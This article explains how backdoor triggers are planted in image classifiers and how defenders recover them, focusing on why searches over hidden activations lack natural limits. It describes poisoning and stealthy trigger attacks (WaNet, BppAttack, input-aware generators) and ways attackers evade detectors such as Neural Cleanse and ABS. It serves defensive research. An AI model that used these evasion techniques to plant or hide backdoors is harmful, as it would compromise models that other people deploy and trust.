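# Recovering backdoor triggers in a network's hidden activations: why the search lacks natural limits and how it is constrained

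## What is a backdoor trigger, and how is one recovered from a model?

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The trigger may be as simple as a coloured square in one corner, which makes the model assign any picture to a class the attacker chose, called the target class. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a face-recognition system that identifies anyone as Bill Gates when a certain symbol appears on or near the face, and a sticker that makes a model classify any traffic sign as a green light.

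A backdoor requires someone to have altered the model first, and in its classic form one trigger then works on every image. An adversarial example, by contrast, is a change computed to make a classifier mislabel one particular image, and it works on unaltered models. Researchers measure a backdoor attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, and by the model's benign accuracy (BA), its accuracy on untriggered inputs. A competent attack has an ASR near 100% and barely changes the BA.

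Attackers usually plant a backdoor through the training data. In BadNets (2017), the earliest attack of this kind, the attacker stamps a small pattern on a random subset of the training images and changes their labels to the target class. During training, the network learns that the pattern predicts that label while also learning its intended task. An attacker can also tamper with the finished model. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the variants, which include altered weights in a published model, a backdoored encoder (a pre-trained network on which other people build classifiers that inherit the backdoor) and single bits flipped in the memory of the machine that runs the model. A company that downloads a model faces both risks, and it cannot clean training data that it doesn't have access to.

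The defender has the model's weights and, normally, a few correctly labelled clean samples. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) uses ten per class. The defender has no triggered image and does not know which class is the target, or whether there is a backdoor at all. Trigger inversion uses optimisation to try to recover the trigger from the model under these conditions. A recovered trigger can help remove the backdoor as well as detect it. The defender can stamp the trigger on clean images, keep the correct labels and train the model a little further on them. On a traffic-sign classifier in the Neural Cleanse experiments, this cut the attack success rate from 97.40% to 0.14% and lowered benign accuracy by 3.6 points.

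A defender can look for the trigger at the input or in the activations inside the network. An activation is the number that a hidden unit outputs for a given input. The activations of one layer form a vector, and the space of all such vectors is that layer's feature space. Choosing a layer splits the model $f$ into a feature extractor $A$, which maps the input to that layer's activations, and a head $B$, which maps those activations to the output, so that $f(x) = B(A(x))$. Defenders usually split the model at the last convolutional layer, the last stage that detects local patterns before the network combines them to predict a class.

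### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse works at the input, in pixel space, and starts from the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. To push the images of all other classes into some class $c$, one normally has to change a great deal of each image. If $c$ is the target of a backdoor, pasting in the trigger is enough, so the smallest universal change that does the job can be no larger than the trigger. For each class, Wang and colleagues therefore solve

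$$\min_{m,\,t}\ \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(c,\ f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot t)\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1 .$$

Here $x$ ranges over the clean images $X$, and $\odot$ multiplies position by position. The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the pattern $t$ has a colour for each pixel. Where $m$ is 1 the pattern replaces the image, where $m$ is 0 the image stays, and values in between blend the two. Earlier attacks used only 0 and 1, but fractions let gradient descent adjust the mask smoothly. The loss $\ell$ is low when the model confidently classifies the stamped images as $c$. The last term sums the mask values to penalize replacing pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs so that the model still classifies more than 99% of the clean images as $c$ once they are stamped. The same pair $(m, t)$ must work for all the images.

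Running this for every class gives one mask size per class, and the method looks for an unusually small one. Each class gets an index, which is its distance from the median size divided by the median of those distances, scaled by a constant so that the unit is comparable to a standard deviation. A class counts as a target if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. The index was above 3 for all six backdoored models tested, which classified digits, traffic signs and faces, and below 2 for their clean counterparts. In the four BadNets models, the recovered pattern appeared where the attacker had put the white square. Its size was nearly right for traffic signs (a mask sum of 14.71 against 16) but much too small for one face model (171 against 576). In a face model with 1,283 classes, the test also falsely flagged 23 classes that were not targets.

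Much of this works only because the search is over pixels. Colour values range from 0 to 255, so the optimiser cannot strengthen a weak trigger by raising a pixel's value without limit. The result is also an image that a defender can inspect. They might see a white square in the bottom right corner, or a blurry aeroplane, and in the second case conclude that the search has only reproduced the target class.

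The diagnosis depends on comparing the sizes of the triggers recovered for each class. Size is measured by summing the mask, which counts replaced pixels, and a pixel is the same unit for every class. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* that every class has a universal trigger if nothing limits its size, since the pattern could cover the entire image. Finding a trigger is therefore not evidence of a backdoor. Even for plain squares, the comparison fails when the planted trigger is too large. On the 32×32 traffic signs, once the planted square grew beyond 14×14 pixels, the size of the recovered mask no longer distinguished the infected class from the uninfected ones.

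### Triggers that are not small patches

Attackers soon turned to triggers that a single small mask and pattern cannot express. The simplest is a colour filter, such as Instagram's Kelvin or Moon, which changes every pixel by an amount that depends on its original colour. Cheng and colleagues use the look of a sunset as the trigger, and train an image-to-image network on sunset photographs to add it to any picture.

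*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern to it. The method draws a random displacement at each point of a coarse 4×4 grid, scales the displacements to a small strength, interpolates them into a smooth field over the whole image, and reads each pixel from its shifted position. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack reaches an ASR of 99.55% with a benign accuracy of 94.15%. The researchers explained the attack to forty people and asked them to tell warped traffic signs from genuine ones. They misjudged 28% of the images, compared with at most 7.7% for older attacks and the 50% expected from guessing.

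Neural Cleanse did, however, detect WaNet models trained in the ordinary way. The pattern it recovered was a scatter of isolated points. The network had learned the pixel-level artefacts that the warp leaves behind instead of the warp itself, and a small static pattern could imitate those artefacts. Nguyen and Tran fixed this with what they call noise mode, which also trains the network on correctly labelled images warped by randomly disturbed versions of the field, so that only the exact warp sets off the backdoor. Models trained this way passed the test on all four datasets. Cheng and colleagues had the same problem with their sunset trigger. Their network learned a purplish tint, and they needed repeated rounds of retraining to remove such easy substitutes. Whether a pixel search finds something small therefore depends on what the network learned from the trigger as well as on the trigger's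 form.

The input-aware dynamic attack (IAD) still uses a mask and a pattern, but they differ for every image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train a generator $g$ jointly with the classifier to take an image $x$ and output a trigger for it. The generator would otherwise drift towards one universal pattern, so they add a diversity loss, $\|x-x'\| / \|g(x)-g(x')\|$, which grows when two different images receive similar triggers. They also train the classifier to give the correct class for images stamped with another image's trigger. On CIFAR-10, the matching trigger succeeds 99.32% of the time, while the model classifies 88.16% of images correctly when the trigger is mismatched. Neural Cleanse finds no small pattern in this model because none works across images.

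BppAttack uses colour quantisation. Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, reduce the colour depth of the image from $b$ bits per channel to $d$, replacing each value by the nearest one that remains:

$$T(x) = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{2^{b}-1}\,(2^{d}-1)\right)\cdot\frac{2^{b}-1}{2^{d}-1}.$$

For 8-bit images, the default setting of $d = 5$ reduces 256 levels to 32. A value of 100 becomes about 98.7, and no value changes by much more than 4. Dithering then spreads each pixel's rounding error over its neighbours, which hides the bands that quantisation can leave in smooth areas. Such small changes are hard for a network to learn, so the training includes adversarial examples as negative cases to steer the model away from other small perturbations and towards the quantisation itself. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 is 99.91%. Human inspectors misjudged 49.4% of the images, which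 is close to chance, compared with 30.9% for WaNet in the same test.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) tested how well the pixel search handles such triggers in *UNICORN*, which is also the name of their own inversion method. They planted eight kinds of backdoors in ResNet18 classifiers for CIFAR-10. They then ran Neural Cleanse and three later methods that also look for a static pattern in pixel space (K-arm, TABOR and TOPO), and stamped each recovered trigger on test images that the search had not seen. The table gives the percentage of those images that were classified as the target class. The planted triggers all score above 95%.

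| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | K-arm | TABOR | TOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (small yellow square) | 92.40 | 89.47 | 94.57 | 92.48 |
| Blend (faint overlaid picture) | 90.75 | 88.24 | 90.32 | 91.74 |
| SIG (sinusoidal stripes) | 89.69 | 91.32 | 86.93 | 89.33 |
| 1977 filter | 63.63 | 65.28 | 68.69 | 69.94 |
| Kelvin filter | 67.46 | 63.54 | 65.02 | 67.24 |
| Moon filter | 73.93 | 72.93 | 68.01 | 70.87 |
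| WaNet | 61.90 | 62.50 | 64.86 | 62.06 |
| BppAttack | 55.83 | 59.84 | 49.01 | 60.18 |

The Blend and SIG triggers cover the whole image, as a filter does, yet the pixel methods score around 90% on them. Blend's overlay and SIG's stripes are the same for every picture, so a static pattern can at least approximate them. Scores drop sharply for triggers that change each image differently, so this variation seems to cause more of the difficulty than how much of the image the trigger covers.

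On WaNet, Neural Cleanse found a static pattern that pushes 61.90% of images into the target class. A static pattern cannot express a warp, so this score does not mean that the search recovered most of WaNet's trigger. A large enough pattern will push as many images into the class in a clean model too. The 92.40% for the patch is lower than the figures in the original Neural Cleanse paper, where every recovered trigger worked on more than 97.5% of images. The original search used the full training set, while this comparison used ten images per class, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

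The contrast is sharper for detection, where a defender must decide whether a model is backdoored. Wang and colleagues trained twenty backdoored and twenty clean models for each of three attacks. Neural Cleanse detected 19 of the 20 models with a patch, 8 of the 20 with WaNet and 2 of the 20 with the 1977 filter, and raised one false alarm among the clean models. UNICORN's recovered triggers score at least 94% on all eight rows of the table, though its developers ran this test and chose the settings.

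### Two meanings of "feature-space trigger"

Papers often call filters, warps and style changes "feature-space" triggers, but the phrase has two meanings that are easy to confuse. One concerns what the attacker does to the image. Cheng and colleagues define a feature-space attack as one in which the difference between the triggered image and the original varies across inputs. Taken literally, this includes even an opaque patch, because the difference between a white square and what it covers varies from picture to picture, and they do count existing pixel attacks as instances. Usage varies even within one research group. UNICORN puts only the warp in "feature space", with filters in a "signal space" and BppAttack in a "numerical space". A trigger that alters the whole image, such as a filter or a warp, can more plainly be called a transformation trigger.

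The other meaning refers to the defender's optimisation problem. The defender applies the mask and the pattern at the layer that separates $A$ from $B$ instead of at the input. With $a = A(x)$, the defender minimises the loss of $B((1-m)\odot a + m\odot t)$ for the target class, where $m$ selects hidden units and $t$ gives activation values. Wang and colleagues use this formulation in FeatureRE, their 2022 inversion method, though the same paper also uses "feature-space Trojans" in the attacker's sense.

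Searching for triggers in a network's hidden activations is attractive because patches and transformations such as warps might be described in the same terms. Even a plain white square changes the hidden activations. In the Neural Cleanse experiments, the 1% of units in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the trigger were enough to activate the backdoor with all the other units set to zero. In the traffic-sign model, the average activation of these units rose from 42.86 on clean images to 304.05 on images with the trigger. But in the same study's digit classifier, it rose from 1.19 to 4.74. An activation of 43 is therefore ordinary for these units in the traffic-sign model but about nine times the average that the trigger produces in the digit classifier.

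## Why is a search over hidden activations so poorly constrained?

An activation of 43 is ordinary in one network and extreme in another, so a defender searching over activations has no obvious limit on the values to try. Wang and colleagues, in their FeatureRE paper, call this the most challenging part of recovering triggers in hidden activations. Unlike pixel values, values in feature space have no strict limits and no meaning a person can interpret, and a search over them may produce a result that doesn't correspond to any physical pattern.

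Moving the Neural Cleanse search to the hidden layer without any other change gives

$$\min_{m,\,t}\ \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(c,\ B((1-m)\odot A(x) + m\odot t)\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1 ,$$

where the pattern $t$ can now take any value at all.

A search over hidden activations can easily find a trigger in a model that has no backdoor. For example, a toy classifier with no backdoor has two hidden units with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$. Its head computes a score, or logit, for each of two classes, $2a_1$ for cat and $a_2$ for dog, and the higher logit decides the class. One photograph of a cat produces the activations (3, 1), so cat wins by 6 to 1. A search for a dog trigger can use a mask that selects only unit 2 and a pattern that sets it to 7, so that dog wins by 7 to 6, even though $a_2$ never exceeds 4 on photographs of real dogs. A large enough value would make dog win on any other picture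 of a cat.

### Hidden units have no fixed scale

Real dogs reach only $a_2 = 4$, but this maximum is not a fixed limit that rules out $a_2 = 7$. It depends on how the weights are written, and the same classifier can be written with weights that give a different maximum.

Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Let $h$ be the activations of the previous layer, $w$ and $b$ the unit's incoming weights and bias, and $v_j$ the weight from this unit to unit $j$ of the next layer. The unit's activation is $a = \max(0,\, w\cdot h + b)$, and it contributes $v_j a$ to unit $j$. Now multiply $w$ and $b$ by some positive number $c$, and divide every $v_j$ by $c$. Because $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0,z)$ for positive $c$, the contribution becomes

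$$\frac{v_j}{c}\,\max(0,\ c\,w\cdot h + c\,b) \;=\; \frac{v_j}{c}\cdot c\,a \;=\; v_j\,a .$$

The next layer receives the same input as before, so the model gives the same output for every image, with or without a trigger. Only the activation changes, from $a$ to $ca$. A lemma in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves this for every neuron of a fully connected ReLU network. Each unit can have its own $c$, so a layer of 512 units has 512 free scales.

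In the toy classifier, setting $c = 0.1$ for unit 2 raises its outgoing weight from 1 to 10. The cat photograph now produces (3, 0.1), and the logits are still 6 and 1. The search can reach the same dog logit of 7 with only $a_2 = 0.7$. A defender who kept the old limit of 4 would allow this and any other dog logit up to 40. The equivalent limit is now 0.4.

Wang and colleagues give a looser version of this argument. They write that scaling up all the weights by the same factor leaves the network's output the same, which is not quite right. In a network of $L$ layers without biases, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the logits by $c^L$, so the predicted class stays the same but the model's confidence changes. With biases, even the class can change, because in the second layer the weighted input grows by $c^2$ while the bias grows only by $c$. The output stays exactly the same only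 if the outgoing weights shrink as the incoming ones grow. The paper's conclusion that concrete activation values are hard to constrain still holds. It is even stronger after this correction, because each unit has its own free scale and a defender can't fix this by dividing the whole layer by one number.

This derivation doesn't cover every part of a real image classifier. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) extends the result to networks with pooling and with skip connections, the shortcuts in a ResNet that add a layer's input to its output. Units joined by a plain shortcut must then share one scaling factor, as must all the units that one convolutional filter produces at different positions. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) states its version only for networks without normalisation layers, which ResNets normally have. A normalisation layer brings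 each unit to a standard spread, then applies a learned gain and a learned shift. Multiplying the gain and shift by $c$ has the same effect as multiplying the incoming weights and bias by $c$ in a network without normalisation, so the scale is still not fixed. The argument therefore holds for a finished model, where the normalisation statistics no longer change.

Comparisons between units fail for the same reason. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on removing unneeded units from networks, points out that multiplying a unit's activation by $s$ multiplies its variance by $s^2$. Rescaling units separately can therefore put them in any order of variance. This is also a problem for a defender who looks for suspicious units by picking the largest or most variable activations. The paper instead ranks units by variance times the squared length of the outgoing weight vector, so the factors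 $s^2$ and $1/s^2$ cancel. In the toy classifier, unit 2's activation times its outgoing weight is 7 both before and after the rescaling. Such measures don't depend on the arbitrary scale, but they don't establish which values are normal.

How much this matters in practice depends on where the model came from. Models that one laboratory trains by one recipe may well have similar scales, and a fixed limit tuned on some of them could work on the rest. But a defender inspects models from strangers, and an attacker who supplies the finished weights can rescale any unit after training without reducing benign accuracy or attack success rate. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) describes an earlier case of the same problem, in which researchers' measures of how flat the training loss is around a network's weights changed under rescalings that leave the network's function unchanged.

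### Many activation vectors come from no image

Even at a sensible scale, the head $B$ computes an output for any vector of the right length, but the feature extractor $A$ produces only some of those vectors. An activation vector is reachable if some admissible input produces it. ReLU activations are never negative, for instance, so a vector with a negative entry is unreachable, yet $B$ still assigns it a class. Dependencies between units make many more vectors unreachable. If two units both respond to fur, there may be no image that activates one strongly and leaves the other at zero. In the toy classifier, (3, 7) would need an image as cat-like as the photograph of the cat and far more dog-like than any image of a dog.

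A hidden mask tends to create such vectors, because it keeps some activations from one image and overwrites the others. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves a geometric version of this. Suppose the activations of two units, over all natural inputs of one class, fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point gives a point $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the disc, although each value is within its unit's natural range. Every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes has some pair of points that combine to give a point outside it. Separate limits on each unit describe such a box, so no limits the defender chooses can keep the search inside the reachable set.

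An unreachable vector would matter little if $B$ still produced a sensible output from it. Evidence from activation patching suggests that it may not. In activation patching, researchers study what parts of a network do by running it on one input, replacing some of its activations with those from another input, and measuring how the output changes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a replacement can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Their smallest example takes a number $x$, computes three hidden activations $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Unit 1 has no connection to the output. Unit 2 could affect the output, but it is zero for every input, so the output normally depends only on unit 3.

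Patching only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ leaves unit 3 unchanged. With $x = 1$ and a patch from the input 5, the hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch produces this output by turning a difference in unit 1 into activation of unit 2, which no input ever activates, so the direction only appears to carry the value of the input. The reachable vectors all lie on the line $(x, 0, x)$, and (3, 2, 1) is not on it.

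Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone. The right answer is Mary. Earlier work had found that one block of hidden units, in layer 8, contributes almost nothing to this task. The researchers used gradient descent to search that block's activations for a direction that would make the model prefer the wrong name when patched from a sentence with the names in the other order. The direction they found removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. Patching the entire block instead strengthened the preference by 8%.

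The block's output weights turn 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space don't influence anything later in the network. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that lies in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%, even though that part does nothing when patched alone. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones, so a successful search is unlikely to reveal what the block has learned.

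In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling any of this an illusion. They apply the same test to unit 3 of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as genuinely carrying the signal. Without the part of its direction that the output weights cancel, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the right answer also fails the test. They also find the GPT-2 evidence weak. The patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and the measure behind the 46.7% can show a drop of about 50% when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so three contributions of this size would change the answer.

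The objections about the measure are fair, and the 46.7% is less impressive than it sounds. But the two groups largely agree on the geometry, which matters more for trigger inversion than their dispute over the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues write that the activations that inputs can produce generally do not span the whole space, and they regard the effects as facts about how representations are arranged. Their counterexample also shows that a defender can't validate a recovered direction just by removing the ineffective part and checking whether the direction still works.

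Grant and colleagues construct an example closer to a classifier. Three ReLU units receive four activations, and a positive total output means class A. Class-A inputs activate unit 1 or unit 2, class-B inputs activate neither, and neither class activates unit 3. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class-B vector turns (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The classifier now outputs A, as intended, but only because unit 3 is now active. Moving the vector back into the region between real class-A vectors deactivates unit 3.

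Some departures from natural activations are harmless because later layers ignore them. A trigger search will favour the departures that do change the output, since its loss falls only when the predicted class moves towards the target. None of these experiments involved a backdoor, and patching at least takes its values from real inputs. A search that chooses $t$ freely is even less constrained to stay near natural activations.

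Restricting the search to activations that ordinary images produce could exclude those produced by the trigger. A triggered image is also an admissible input, and it may drive units well past their usual values, as the white square did in the traffic-sign model. Suppose an attacker retrained $A$ in the toy classifier so that a white square drives unit 2 to 7, and changed nothing else. Then (3, 7) is reachable, and $a_2 = 7$ correctly describes the planted trigger.

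This backdoored model has the same head as the clean one and the same activations on every clean image. The search formula at the start of this section depends only on $B$ and the values $A(x)$ for clean $x$, so the optimisation problem is the same for both models, and a defender cannot use it to distinguish them, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The case is extreme, because ordinary poisoning also changes the head and usually leaves some trace there. A backdoored encoder comes close to this case, because its attacker does not need to change the head. To distinguish the two models, a defender has to run altered inputs through $A$ and see which activations they produce.

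### Clean models have hidden triggers too

A search can find a reachable trigger even in a model with no backdoor. If a photograph of a dog produces the activations (1, 4) in the toy classifier, then setting both units to these values makes the model classify every picture as a dog. This vector is reachable and lies within the range of real dogs, but it represents only a dog. A clean model has vectors like this for every class it can recognise.

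In pixel space, the size of the mask helps to rule out such results. Counting hidden units is much less informative. Consider a head that computes the logits $Wa + \beta$, with one row of weights in $W$ for each class. Raising unit $k$ by $\delta$ increases the lead of class $c$ over class $j$ by

$$(W_{ck} - W_{jk})\,\delta .$$

If unit $k$ has a larger weight for $c$ than for any other class, a large enough $\delta$ on that unit alone makes the model classify every image the defender holds as $c$, as in the toy classifier. Training tends to produce units with a larger weight for one class than for the others, so a clean model could easily have a one-unit trigger for many of its classes. A defender who compared mask sizes across classes, as in Neural Cleanse, would then find a mask size of one for many of them.

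Limits on $t$ prevent the most extreme cases, but the number of units needed then depends on how the network spreads the evidence for each class. A class that relies on a few strong units will get a small mask even without a backdoor, while a class that relies on many weak units will get a large one.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments with FeatureRE, loosening the limits on the search led to more false alarms on clean models. The method reports a backdoor when it finds a trigger that obeys several limits and succeeds more than 80% of the time. They ran it on 20 clean CIFAR-10 classifiers and 20 that contained the input-aware attack. When they raised the share of the feature space that the mask may cover from 3% to 5% and then 10%, the number of clean models flagged rose from 0 to 1 and then 2. Allowing a larger change to the image, in three steps, raised the number from 0 to 1 and then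 3. However, at the tight 3% limit the method missed three of the backdoored models instead of one. Differences of one or two models in twenty are too small to establish a rate, and every setting included constraints that the bare search lacks. Still, the results suggest that a verdict of "backdoored" depends heavily on where the defender sets the limits.

### A list of activations describes nothing visible

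Suppose a search returns a mask on units 17, 203 and 341 with the values 2.1, 0.4 and 5.8. These numbers could describe a white square, a colour filter or the ordinary look of an aeroplane, and a defender can't tell which without an image to inspect. The defender also can't tell whether 5.8 is large, because the corresponding value in a rescaled copy of the same model might be 0.058.

Labels based on what a unit responds to, such as the images that activate it most, are a weak guide to what the unit does. Individual neurons often play several roles, as Wu and colleagues note in their discussion of language models. A unit that responds to fur might also respond to carpets, and a combination of three such units need not represent the combination of their labels. Wu and colleagues also cite experiments on a larger GPT-2 model in which activations that correlated strongly with a concept had little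 or no effect on the model's predictions when the concept was in use.

Another option is to search for an image whose activations match the recovered vector, but none exists if the vector is unreachable. Even if it is reachable, many different images may match because a feature extractor discards much of its input, and some may look like noise.

A trigger recovered only as activation values is also less useful to the defender than a visible one. Neural Cleanse could stamp its recovered trigger on clean photographs and successfully retrain the model on them, but a defender can't stamp three activation values on a photograph or tell users what to watch for. They can still alter the selected units inside the network, though this may reduce accuracy on clean images if the network also uses those units to classify them.

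### What a constraint has to supply

A useful constraint must supply a scale, reachability, specificity and readability, each of which gives a test that a recovered trigger should pass. The result of the scale test must stay the same when a unit's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by $c$ and its outgoing weights are divided by $c$. A limit set relative to the same unit's activations on clean images meets this condition, because the trigger's activation and the clean activations change by the same factor.

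Reachability requires that for a clean image $x$ there is an admissible input $x'$ with

$$A(x') \approx (1-m)\odot A(x) + m\odot t .$$

The search is specific only if the same search on a clean model fails or returns something measurably worse. To be readable, the result must include an image, or a transformation of images, that a person can look at.

A method that produces the input $x'$, as FeatureRE does with a trigger generator, can check reachability directly and lets the defender inspect the input. This does not ensure specificity. A generator with no limit on how it changes a picture could paint a dog over every cat, and a clean model would correctly classify the result as a dog. The defender still has to decide how much a trigger may change an image, which pixel-space searches control by limiting the size of the mask.

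## Can the activations of clean inputs set the bounds?

A defender who has a few clean images can run them through $A$, record each hidden unit's activations, and compare recovered values with them. A value of 5.8 is high if the unit never exceeds 2 on clean images and ordinary if it often reaches 20.

### Which comparisons survive a rescaling

Suppose unit $k$ has a maximum activation $M_k$, a mean $\bar a_k$ and a standard deviation $s_k$ on the clean images. The defender can express a recovered value $t_k$ as a fraction of the maximum, $t_k/M_k$, or as a number of standard deviations from the mean, $(t_k-\bar a_k)/s_k$. Neither measure changes when the unit is rescaled. The percentile of $t_k$, which is the share of clean activations below it, does not change either, because rescaling keeps the values in the same order. However, a percentile cannot distinguish a value just above the clean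 maximum from one a hundred times larger, since both exceed all the clean activations.

Clean activations give no useful bound for a unit that outputs zero on every clean image, as a unit that responds only to the trigger would. Its maximum and standard deviation are zero however the unit is scaled, so the clean images contain no information about which values are large for it.

Limits on single units also ignore how units vary together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

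$$d(a)^2 = (a-\bar a)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\bar a),$$

where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how strongly each pair of units rises and falls together. If two units have mean 2, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the vectors (3, 3) and (3, 1) are equally ordinary unit by unit. Their distances from the mean are about 1.0 and 4.5, because the two units rarely move in opposite directions. Rescaling the units by a diagonal matrix $D$ changes $a-\bar a$ to $D(a-\bar a)$ and $\Sigma$ to $D\Sigma D$, and the factors cancel.

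$\Sigma$ is hard to estimate. With a hundred clean images and a layer of 512 units, the activations have no variation in at least 413 directions, so the estimated $\Sigma$ has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal, but the constant has more effect on units whose activations are on a small scale, so the distance again depends on each unit's scale. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation first avoids this. Even then, the distance in most directions would depend on the added constant and not on the data.

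In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues describe defences that use robust estimates of the mean and covariance to find poisoned images in a training set. The data for these defences includes triggered images, which are not available in trigger inversion. Abbasi and colleagues also warn that an attacker can craft poisoned images to mimic clean activation statistics.

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) uses no clean images. It feeds random noise to the feature extractor to get a coarse range of activations, then sends random activation vectors into the head to trigger a possible backdoor. It draws these vectors from a normal distribution whose spread depends on the observed range if the layer can output negative values, and uniformly between 0 and 1 if it can't. The fixed range from 0 to 1 is vulnerable to rescaling. Because the values are drawn independently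 for each unit, they will also often form combinations that no image produces.

### Stimulating one unit at a time

In *ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation), Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) scan a model one hidden unit at a time. They assume that a successful backdoor leaves at least one "compromised" unit that can by itself raise the output for the target class.

ABS runs the model on a clean image, then varies the activation of one unit in a layer while holding the layer's other units at their values for that image. It records the logit of every class as a function of the varied activation. In the paper's illustration, a unit has an activation of 20 on a clean image, and the logit for "car" peaks sharply when the activation is near 70.

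ReLU bounds the sampling range below at zero but sets no upper bound. Liu and colleagues find one by sampling outwards from the observed activation until every logit's curve is straight, then widening the steps to confirm it, rather than by taking it from clean images. This handles the scale problem quite well, since rescaling a unit stretches its curves horizontally without changing the height of their peaks. For a unit that feeds the logits directly, however, the curves are straight from the start, so the highest value occurs wherever the sampling stops.

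ABS then ranks the units. For each unit and class, it measures how far the unit can raise the class's logit above its original value on each clean image from another class. It keeps the smallest rise, since a backdoor should work on all of these images. A unit's score is its rise for the class it raises most minus its rise for the second, because a unit that raises two classes about equally has probably learned a feature they share.

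High-scoring units may be harmless. In a model for handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues compared a benign unit and a compromised one with similar curves. Over all inputs, including triggered ones, the benign unit's activation never exceeded 1.8, and at that level it had no effect on the class. A triggered image raised the compromised unit's activation to 10.4. The peak in the benign unit's curve was an artefact of activations that none of the inputs produced.

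A defender has no triggered images for this comparison, so ABS searches for an input that activates the suspicious unit $k$. With $x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot t$, the search for a patch minimises

$$w_1\,\Delta_{\text{others}}(x,x') \;-\; w_2\,a_k(x') \;+\; w_3\,\|m\|_1 ,$$

where $\Delta_{\text{others}}$ measures the change in the layer's other activations and $w_1,w_2,w_3$ are fixed weights. A heavy extra penalty applies when the mask covers more than a set share of the image, normally 6%. For filters, ABS replaces the mask and pattern with one layer of transformation that combines each pixel with the maximum, minimum and average of its neighbourhood, and rewards similarity to the original image. Benign units tend to share their inputs with other units, which makes it hard to raise one of them alone.

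Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored models and 144 clean ones, with one clean image per class. The triggers recovered from backdoored models sent at least 77% of clean images to the target class, and usually 90% or more. In clean models, the best "trigger" sent 80% of images to the target class for two of the CIFAR-10 architectures. Some of these false triggers looked like antlers and caused the models to classify other images as deer.

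A natural feature this strong passes the reachability test, and no range of clean activations would rule it out. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) call such features intrinsic backdoors in *MM-BD* and consider how to exclude them in general an open problem. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes one attempt, which uses clean activations to set directions instead of ranges. The detector's loss penalises feature directions that correlate positively with a class's own features.

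The ABS paper uses different measures to compare ABS with Neural Cleanse. The "detection accuracy" of 90% to 100% for ABS is the average success rate of the recovered triggers, while the figure for Neural Cleanse is the share of models it detected. ABS still looks useful on these attacks because the gap between backdoored and clean models is wide.

ABS's results on other attacks are weaker. In the MM-BD experiments, it performed poorly on additive triggers, such as a faint chessboard spread over the image or a change to a single pixel. Liu and colleagues had recovered additive triggers, but from models in which the attacker poisoned half the training data, which may explain the difference. They also tried three adaptive attacks designed to spread the backdoor's effect across several units or keep triggered activations close to clean ones. ABS still found every backdoor, though it had to examine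 40 candidate units instead of ten. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attack that requires several units to act together could defeat it.

### Clipping activations to a clean range

Limiting activations can also repair a model without recovering the trigger. Cheng, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that backdoor attacks shift the largest value in an activation map more than its overall magnitude, and used this to choose which units to prune. Clipping instead keeps the units and caps their activations.

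The MM-BD paper explains the high values with a linear model. Let the logit of class $c$ be $w_c\cdot x$, and suppose that training gives every image a margin of at least $\tau$ over the other classes. For a clean image of class $s$, $(w_s-w_t)\cdot x\ge\tau$. After the attacker adds a trigger $v$ and relabels the image as $t$, $(w_t-w_s)\cdot(x+v)\ge\tau$. Adding the two gives

$$(w_t-w_s)\cdot v \;\ge\; 2\tau .$$

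The trigger has to cancel the evidence for the true class and then produce a margin for the target class. *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (2023) extends the argument to deep networks for small additive triggers, as a first-order approximation. But the inequality concerns the trigger's total effect, which can reach $2\tau$ through one very large activation or through small changes to hundreds of units. Clipping should work much better in the first case.

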